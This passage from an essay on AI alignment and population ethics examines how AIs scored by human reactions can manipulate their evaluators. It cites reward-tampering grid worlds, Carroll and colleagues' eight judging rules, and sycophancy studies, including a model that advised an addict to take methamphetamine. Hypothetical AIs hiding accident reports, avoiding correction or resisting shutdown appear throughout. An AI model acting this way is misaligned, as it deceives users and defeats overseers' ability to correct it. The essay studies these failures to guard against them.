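For choices like this one, mental-state dependence still requires giving up one of the conditions, but makes it harder to see which. A total utilitarian at least knows that she has accepted the Repugnant Conclusion, while Ruth's society might not learn which condition it had given up until the AI acted on her scores.

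The problem remains even if the framework is meant only to describe what a society wants. If Ruth prefers M to A, C to M and A to C, a function that gives each population a single number can't describe her preferences accurately. It has to reverse at least one of them or record a tie where she has a preference.

Letting the ranking depend on the starting point also creates a problem. Suppose a society begins at A and updates its function regularly. Each time, the evaluators see nothing repugnant in a plan that makes the population 1% larger and everyone's welfare 1% lower. After about 700 steps, there are more than 10,000 billion people, all with welfare below 0.1. No generation has approved a change that was repugnant by its own standards, yet the society has arrived at Z. A fixed ranking that put A above Z would have to count at least one of those steps as a change for the worse.

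The simplified version of Aliman and Kester's framework, in which people vote on parameters and weights, can't use the claimed escape from the impossibility theorems. If its fixed formula ranks all possible populations by welfare, it must violate at least one of their conditions.

### Choosing actions instead of ranking populations

The theorem from 2000 is about which populations are better, whereas Aliman and Kester ask what a society should want an AI to do. These questions can have different answers. Parfit suggested that a woman may be permitted to have a child with a mild disability if her only alternative is to have no child. But if she could have the same child without the disability, choosing the disability would be wrong. What she may do depends on her other options, so judgements about actions needn't be transitive the way "better than" is supposed to be.

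This seems to offer a way out of the circle. We could say that it is permissible to choose M when the only alternative is A, but wrong to choose M when C is also available. In *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity*, Arrhenius shows that this doesn't solve the problem. He adds a fourth option, D, in which 10,000 billion people might have a welfare of 0.3. If all four options are available, plausible conditions about right and wrong lead to these steps:

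1. Choosing C is wrong, because D has the same number of people and all of them are better off.
2. If choosing C is wrong, so is choosing M, which is less equal than C and has a lower average.
3. If choosing M is wrong, so is choosing A, because the people in A would be better off in M and the extra people in M have lives worth living.
4. If choosing A is wrong, so is choosing D, because life in D is barely worth living.

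If we accept all the conditions, we will face some choices where every option is wrong, but Arrhenius thinks an acceptable morality should always leave us something permissible to do. We have to either reject one of the conditions or accept that these moral dilemmas exist.

A maximiser would never reach this impasse, because at least one of the four options always has the highest score. But it can't respect all four conditions, even if the people who wrote its utility function want it to. The theorem also applies if the AI's scores can depend on which other options are available, so Aliman and Kester can't avoid the problem just by saying that they rank actions instead of populations.

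The theorem still allows a utility function that depends on the transition to penalise genocide. Its conditions apply only when other things are equal, which excludes options that violate rights or break promises. But the AI might have to choose between four empty planets, all of which it can settle without harming anyone, and the conflict would then return.

### Leaving some comparisons open

Eckersley would let the AI be uncertain about which outcome is better. One method is a partial order, which lets the AI rank one population above another, rank them as equal, or treat them as incomparable.

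Eckersley proves that at least two comparisons must be uncertain in any circle of this kind. To see why one isn't enough, suppose the AI is sure that C is better than M and that M is better than A, but is uncertain how A compares with C. Transitivity implies that C is better than A, so the third comparison can't be uncertain.

His other method is to give the AI probabilities. Three transitive orders each agree with two of our judgements about A, M and C and violate the third:

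| Order, best first | Judgement it violates |
|---|---|
| C, M, A | A is better than C |
| M, A, C | C is better than M |
| A, C, M | M is better than A |

If each order has a probability of one third, the AI has a one in three chance of violating each judgement. Eckersley proves that it can't do better, because in a circle with n steps, at least one judgement always has at least a 1/n chance of being violated.

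The AI still has to act. If it averaged the three orders' scores into one number per population, it would have a fixed utility function again. Eckersley suggests it could choose the action most likely to be best if that action leads the next one by some margin, and otherwise ask a human. In this example, each population has a one in three chance of being best, so the AI would ask. The human has the same conflicting intuitions as everyone else, but she at least knows she is making a contested choice.

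Moberger (2024), in *Impossible Ethics*, compares the conditions of an impossibility theorem to beliefs about a lottery with a trillion tickets and one winner. We can be almost certain that any particular ticket will lose, even though we know that one of these beliefs is false. So an inconsistency among beliefs doesn't necessarily make each one unreliable. This is less reassuring with only six conditions, since at least one of them must have at least a one in six chance of being false.

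Partial orders can also leave too many comparisons undecided. Eckersley gives a theory by the philosopher John Broome as a plausible example of his approach. In a closely related family of theories, one population is better than another only if it scores higher at every critical level within some range. Suppose the range is from 0 to 5, and we compare a hell of 1 billion people at −50 with a heaven of 10 billion people at 80 plus 10,000 billion people at 1. At a critical level of 0, heaven scores 10,800 billion and hell scores −50 billion. At a critical level of 5, heaven scores −39,250 billion and hell scores −55 billion. On this theory, heaven is therefore not better than hell. Thornley (2023), in *Papers in Population Ethics*, proves that every theory in this family has an implication of this kind or its mirror image, in which adding slightly bad lives to hell stops it from being worse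 than heaven.

Thornley also discusses lexical theories, which rank "higher goods" such as autonomy above any amount of "lower goods" such as sensual pleasure. If only the lives in A contain higher goods, no number of lives in Z can outweigh those in A. Lexical theories avoid the six theorems that Arrhenius developed between 2000 and 2011 by rejecting an assumption they all share, that we can get from any level of welfare to any other in a finite number of small steps. But Thornley gives new versions of the theorems that involve risk and apply to lexical theories too. These versions matter more for AI, because a maximiser nearly always chooses between gambles.

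Eckersley also conjectures that powerful AI systems with uncertain goals won't try to disempower people unless those people threaten a wide range of the goals the systems might have. He offers no proof, and the exception may be large, because people who might switch an AI off threaten almost any goal it could have.

Even so, Eckersley's remedy addresses the theorems more directly than mental-state dependence does, because it lets the AI represent the conflict. The two approaches could be combined if evaluators could say they can't rank two populations and the AI didn't treat that answer as a tie.

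### How much the theorems matter in practice

Arrhenius has also helped to argue that his theorems may not matter much for policy. In *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?*, Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears (2020) suggest that the rival theories may all recommend the same climate policy, in which case nobody has to choose between them first. They also suggest that policymakers need to rank only a limited range of populations. The original theorems cover every logically possible population, however large, but Arrhenius and colleagues prove that some theories satisfy bounded versions of all the conditions.

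This is reassuring about an AI that runs a village's water supply, because it will never have to choose between A and Z. Eckersley is more concerned, because a system that divides a hospital's budget between fertility treatment and care for the dying already has to make related trade-offs. He also warns that many small decisions can add up to an outcome nobody would have approved.

The range of populations open to a much more powerful AI is limited only if something constrains the AI. Its designers could forbid any plan that raises the population above 15 billion, which would rule out Z. But an AI that maximised total welfare would still choose 15 billion people at a welfare level of 54 over 10 billion at 80, because the total would be 810 billion instead of 800 billion. Many people would object to that choice too, although it would be a far smaller mistake than Z.

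## Changing the evaluator instead of the world

An AI that works from Ruth's reactions can raise its score by improving the village or by changing Ruth. In Aliman and Kester's formula, her score for a plan depends on her bodily signals, her past experience and what her senses take in, and a capable AI could influence all of these. It might choose the news she reads, become her closest friend or drug her tea. Changing her in these ways would in effect remove her conscience, as Bostrom's AI removed its own to escape guilt. This is the most serious objection to mental-state dependence, because the proposal relies on the evaluator to prevent perverse instantiation and the AI can alter the evaluator.

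The AI gains from this only if the score comes at least partly from the altered person. The same is true of the plan to rewire everybody to want only to lie on the ground.

### An honest plan and a manipulative one

Suppose the village AI has two plans for the next few years. Under the honest plan, it repairs the water pipes, and Ruth gives each year a 6. Under the manipulative plan, it lets the pipes rust and spends the first year on slanted news and flattery, until Ruth is proud of the village's brown water. Ruth as she is now gives every year of this plan a 1, but the altered Ruth gives every year a 10, including, in retrospect, the first.

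| Who judges | Honest, two years | Manipulative, two years | Honest, three years | Manipulative, three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth as she is now | 12 | 2 | 18 | 3 |
| Ruth as she is when the plan ends | 12 | 20 | 18 | 30 |
| Ruth as she is in each year | 12 | 11 | 18 | 21 |

If the present Ruth judges everything, honesty scores higher however long the plan lasts. If the Ruth who exists at the end judges everything, manipulation outscores honesty 10 to 6 even in a one-year plan.

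The third rule sounds the fairest because the person living through each year judges it, but its result depends on how far ahead the AI plans. Over n years, the manipulative plan scores 1 + 10(n − 1) and the honest plan scores 6n, so manipulation scores lower over two years but higher over three or more. It scores 5 points less than honesty in the year of persuasion and 4 points more in each later year, so a longer plan makes up the initial loss.

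All three rules make utility depend on Ruth's mental state, so a designer who has decided on mental-state dependence still has to choose among them.

### What happens at the next revision

Aliman and Kester seem to favour the present Ruth. They object to functions that reflect people's "future selves" and ignore their "current selves", and they assume that the evaluator does not change while she gives her scores.

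Scoring the whole transition helps here too. The slanted news is part of the manipulative plan, so if Ruth hears the plan in full, she can give it a 1 because of what it would do to her. As long as the AI uses scores Ruth has already given, and she understood what she was scoring, the honest plan scores higher.

But society revises the function regularly, and at the next revision Ruth gives her scores as the person she is by then. The AI's incentives depend on how it treats revisions when it plans ahead, which Aliman and Kester don't specify. It might aim for a high score each year from whatever function is in force that year, or from the current function in every future year. Either design gives the AI a reason to interfere with the revision.

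The village bus example shows both. With the voters' average weight on safety at about 0.53, the bus takes the convenient route, which scores about 0.69 per person. An AI that maximizes whatever function is in force would score higher if the voters were more one-sided. The convenient route would score 0.9 if they cared only about convenience, and the safer route would score 0.9 if they cared only about safety. The AI has no reason to prefer one extreme over the other, but it has a reason to push the voters to either one before the next vote.

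An AI that serves the current function forever gains nothing from one-sided voters, but it can lose if the voters change their minds. Suppose a few accidents would raise the average weight on safety to 0.7 at the next vote. The bus would then switch to the safer route, which scores only 0.62 by the current function. The AI can avoid this loss by hiding the accident reports or getting the vote postponed.

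Aliman and Kester call the security of the utility function "essential" and suggest using a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter secretly, to protect it from tampering by malevolent people. That would protect the stored formula, but neither bus AI changes the formula, and the blockchain would record whatever the manipulated voters chose.

Checking how satisfied people are with their AI wouldn't expose the manipulation either, since the altered Ruth is more satisfied than she would have been under the honest plan.

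### Letting present people judge the future

Hibbard found the same problem in his own design. He wanted an AI to learn a detailed model of every living person, simulate possible futures, and ask each modelled person to rate her life in each future from 0 to 1. The AI would then maximise the average rating. He realised that the AI could raise the ratings by altering the people, and gave the example of an AI that operates on a man's brain so that the man rewards it whether or not it helps him.

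Hibbard's solution is to rate the future using models of people as they are now. The model of present-day Ruth explores a simulation of the future village for as long as she likes, then rates it. The AI gains nothing by operating on Ruth's brain, since the rating comes from Ruth as she was before the operation. Hibbard also fixes the list of people at the present date, so the AI has no reason to create new people who are easy to please.

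This closely resembles the virtual reality sessions that Aliman and Kester propose, except that the AI consults models of people instead of real people. It can therefore collect ratings for far more futures than anyone could sit through. But a maximiser can exploit any mistakes in the models.

Hibbard doesn't want an AI to follow present values for ever, though. He asks whether we would want today's world run according to the prejudices of past centuries, and concludes that an AI with outdated values is a bigger risk than one whose values change. He therefore makes periodic relearning of people's values part of the AI's definition, so it happens whether or not the AI's current utility function favours it.

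This prevents the AI from deciding not to relearn, but an AI that expects to relearn could still influence what it will find. To prevent that, the designers also have to control how the AI thinks about its own future.

### Agents that can change their own goals

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies this in a small grid world where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on two tiles that change the rewards directly.

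What the agent does depends on how it plans:

- An ordinary reinforcement learning agent, which maximises the reward it will actually receive, sets both rewards to positive and collects rocks and diamonds alike.
- An agent that judges the whole future by its current reward function, and foresees that a correction would change its later behaviour, keeps away from the user and collects rocks.
- An agent that judges the future by its current reward function, but plans as if that function will never change, has no reason to avoid the user or touch the tiles. The user corrects it, and it collects diamonds.

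The agent that avoids the user is in the same position as the AI that hides the accident reports. The last agent in the list does what Aliman and Kester need, since it acts on today's scores and doesn't interfere when people revise them. It may push rocks into the goal area and later have to push them out again, and it won't protect its reward function from accidental damage. But these drawbacks are small for a society that wants to be able to change its mind.

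The proof that this agent won't tamper assumes that the reward function is "private", meaning it can affect the world only through the agent's actions. A program on the agent's own computer might meet this condition, but Ruth's values don't, because they also affect how she votes, shops and washes. Suppose the current function rewards saving water. An AI that ignores all future revisions can still save water by persuading the villagers that baths are vulgar. Their new opinion will then affect how they vote on the next revision, even though the AI isn't trying to influence it. Ruth could give this plan a low score if she heard about it, but the simplified formula, in which people vote on parameters, could do so only if it had an entry for persuasion.

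*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) considers an agent that learns its goal while pursuing it. The paper shows that such an agent may steer the learning towards a goal that is easier to achieve, refuse to learn, or "learn" something it already knows. It may even choose a course of action that is worse than another by every goal it might have.

A small example shows how that last, seemingly impossible result can happen. Suppose the village AI has ten truckloads of material and will ask Ruth whether to use them on wells or roads. Each truckload is worth 1 point if the goal is wells and 3 if the goal is roads. Left alone, Ruth will choose wells, and the AI will score 10. If it spends four truckloads on bribing her to choose roads, it can put the other six into roads and score 18, so it bribes her. But it could have produced more roads and more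 wells without bribing her, by putting nine truckloads into roads and one into wells. The AI rejects this option because the unbribed Ruth would score it by wells alone and give it 1.

Armstrong and colleagues define two properties that would rule out this kind of steering. A learning process is "unriggable" if the agent can't push it towards an easier goal. It is "uninfluenceable" if it works by discovering facts about the environment, which the agent can't choose. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and the reverse holds if the range of possible environments is large enough.

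One way to make the learning uninfluenceable is to use what people would have wanted if the AI had behaved differently. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that predicts how the user would have set its reward function if it had followed some fixed, harmless policy. The village AI might predict what Ruth would think in three years if it had only kept the pumps running and sent her no news. In that case Ruth would not have learned to love brown water, so the honest plan scores higher. The AI can also take into account other changes of mind that she may have had for her own reasons.

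But the imaginary Ruth hasn't lived through what the AI really did. If the real Ruth sees a disaster caused by the AI and demands a change, the AI may ignore her, because she would not have made that demand under the harmless policy.

### Eight answers to the question of who judges

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the most general treatment of the problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They suppose that how a person evaluates events depends on her "cognitive state", which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and that an AI can change this state. This concept of cognitive state is very close to Aliman and Kester's mental state.

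Carroll and colleagues also argue that making the cognitive state an input to a single reward function, which is in effect what Aliman and Kester do, doesn't avoid the difficulty. If we read such a function as telling the AI to let the person judge each moment as she is at that moment, it rewards manipulation over long periods. Otherwise, it leaves open whose judgement counts.

The paper's main example is Bob, whose AI can expose him to conspiracy theories. Bob rates this −100 at first, but 100 once he has become a conspiracy theorist. If the AI leaves him alone, he rates each step 10. Leaving him alone therefore scores higher over two steps (20 to 0), but converting him scores higher over three (100 to 30).

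Most people will say the original Bob should decide. But Carroll and colleagues also describe Diana, who is lying exhausted on the sofa, scrolling through bad news. Her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She hates being nudged when she is tired, but once she is energetic she is glad of the nudges and wants them to continue. Her scores are identical to Bob's, yet many people will side with the later Diana. A rule based only on the scores has to treat both cases alike, so it will get at least one of them wrong.

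Any formula that reduces a mental state to a number has this difficulty. The difficulty is smaller for Aliman and Kester's original proposal, in which the evaluator knows the story behind the numbers, but she still has to judge that story while in some mental state.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules:

| Rule | Who judges | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as she is at each moment | Rewards changing her if the benefit lasts long enough |
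| Final reward | The person as she is at the end | Rewards any change that makes her approve afterwards |
| Initial reward | The person as she is at the start | Can lock in her original views |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have become without the AI | The AI can't help her improve on that, and may still influence her |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the AI must not alter how she would have changed | May leave the AI almost nothing to do |
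| Myopic reward | The person now, about the next step only | Still allows quick tricks, and makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged reward | The person in one chosen state, such as an idealised one | Somebody has to choose the state |
| Unambiguous desirability | The person in every state she could reach, all of whom must prefer the AI's plan to inaction or be indifferent | May permit only inaction |

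The initial-reward rule is the one that protects Ruth from the manipulative plan, but it has two faults that matter for Aliman and Kester. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI first learns his values, the AI will keep him that way. Asking him again every year may not help, because he will keep giving the same answer. Regular revision corrects a function only if the people revising it can still notice that something is wrong.

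The rule can also make someone miserable. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he will hate being one. An AI that serves his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, even though the later Derek rates every day −10.

Requiring every possible self to agree is much safer, and it permits influence that all of Bob's or Diana's selves would welcome. In both examples, however, the only option they all accept is for the AI to do nothing. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either accept a very cautious AI or take a position on which kinds of influence are acceptable.

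### Preferences that people have adapted

Philosophers were arguing about which kinds of influence are acceptable long before people worried about AI. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discusses the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox stops wanting the grapes only because he can't get them, which Elster calls an adaptive preference. Elster distinguishes this from the case of someone who deliberately trains herself to enjoy what she can have, because she chose the change, while the fox's desires changed without his noticing.

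The economist Amartya Sen used a survey from 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, to show how misleading such preferences can be. In the survey, 48.5% of widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, compared with only 2.5% of widows, although widows were an especially deprived group. An AI that relied on these answers to allocate medical care would favor the widowers.

Hardship and custom had shaped the widows' views without anyone manipulating them to raise a score. So Ruth's present state isn't a perfectly authentic starting point either. The best reason to prefer it to her later state is that the AI hasn't yet had a chance to alter it. That is a good reason, but it doesn't make her present views right.

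Parfit's example of a young Russian socialist makes present-state evaluation look noble. The socialist will inherit a large estate and wants to give the land to the peasants. He fears that he will be more conservative by then, so he signs a document that gives the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it, even if he asks. Many readers feel that she should keep the promise. Far fewer would feel this if the young man were a bigot who wanted to stop his older, kinder self from helping a minority, so the order in which the two selves come can't determine whether she should keep the promise.

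Donald Bruckner, in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009), argues that a preference can be respectable even if a person formed it by adapting to her options. Many people, for example, sensibly learn to love the town they can afford to live in. His test is roughly whether the person would still endorse the preference on reflection.

This test separates some good changes from bad ones. Ruth might well lose her pride in brown water if she learned how she got it, while Diana knows what her trainer did and is pleased. But an AI that can change what Ruth likes may also be able to change how she reflects, and then the altered Ruth will pass the test.

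Judging the process that changes a person is safer than judging the person who results, which gives Aliman and Kester's framework an advantage over one that scores outcomes. Because the evaluator scores the transition, she can welcome piano lessons that will change her taste in music and refuse a year of slanted news. She will sometimes refuse a change that she would later have been grateful for, as Diana does when she is tired. That is probably acceptable when the alternative is to let a powerful AI decide what she will be grateful for.

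### An AI that is unsure what people want

The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes a different remedy in *Human Compatible* (2019). He thinks the mistake is to give the AI a definite goal. The AI he proposes would aim to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what they are, and use people's behaviour as evidence about them.

This changes what the AI gains by asking. Suppose there is a 60% chance that Ruth would value its plan at 10 and a 40% chance that she would value it at −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the AI asks first, and Ruth approves the plan only if it is good for her, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so the AI asks. Russell and several colleagues analysed a choice of this form in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), in which a robot lets a human switch it off because the human may know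 something it doesn't.

The AI also has no reason to drug Ruth into agreeing. If she says yes whatever the plan is like, her answer carries no information, and the expected value falls back to −2. An AI that maximised Ruth's approval would gain as much from a drugged yes as from a sincere one, but Russell's AI uses approval only as evidence of what it is trying to achieve.

This is a large improvement, but it depends on the AI knowing which answers to trust. Everitt and colleagues point out that the AI never observes people's true preferences, so it can't learn from experience how those preferences relate to what people say. The designers have to specify that. If they assume that Ruth always answers sensibly, the AI may mistake a drugged yes for a real one. An AI that wrongly considers her unreliable may dismiss a genuine correction. And since the AI values information, it might question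 her far more forcefully than she would like.

Russell's approach also assumes there is a definite fact for the AI to be uncertain about. In the two-plan example, the AI could know exactly what the present Ruth and the altered Ruth would prefer and still not know which of them to serve. Carroll and colleagues, who include Russell, find the problem remains even if the AI has complete knowledge of people's preferences and how they change. Uncertainty about Ruth's values makes the AI more careful, but someone still has to tell it which changes to her values are legitimate.

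### Language models trained on approval

Developers already train AI systems on human reactions, so researchers can check whether this encourages manipulation. Carroll and colleagues compare the standard way of training language models to the final-reward rule, because people rate an answer after it has had its effect on them. An answer that flatters the rater or hides its mistakes can earn a better rating than an honest one. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

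The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 25 April 2025. Users soon reported that the model praised terrible ideas and encouraged angry or impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believed that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because its standard tests looked good and trial users seemed to like it.

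OpenAI had thus consulted evaluators before release, much as Aliman and Kester recommend, and the evaluators' approval was part of the problem. But the public noticed within days, so most of the evaluators had not changed too much to object.

Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues tested the mechanism directly in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, presented in 2025. They trained a small language model, Llama 3 8B, on ratings from simulated users in settings such as therapy and travel booking. The model learned to manipulate users to get good ratings. In one conversation, it advised a recovering addict to take some methamphetamine to get through the week. When only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the model learned to recognise them and behaved normally with everyone else. Extra safety training helped in some settings but made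 the manipulation subtler in others.

The users in this experiment were language models, which may be easier to win over than people. But the experiment shows that an AI can learn to manipulate without a written utility function or any long-term plan.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues compared 11 leading models with people who gave advice on the same situations. The models endorsed the user's actions about 50% more often. The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or one less ready to agree. Those who talked to the sycophantic model became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to make peace. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to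 use it again.

So the sycophantic model changed its evaluators and got higher scores from them. The change was modest, and the experiments don't show how long it lasted. But the participants had only one short conversation, while many people talk to such models every day.

In *Who's in Charge? Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World LLM Usage* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues looked for effects of this kind in ordinary use. They used an automated method to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that risked distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by agreeing that other people were persecuting him. Severe cases made up fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, though they were more common when people discussed their relationships. Users rated the riskier conversations higher than average.

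Ratings fell below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values because of what the model said, and some of them expressed regret. These users could still tell that something had gone wrong, so a revision based on their judgement might correct it. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still gave good ratings. Few users rate their conversations, so this pattern is only suggestive, but we would expect it if the AI had changed the judgement that a revision would rely on.
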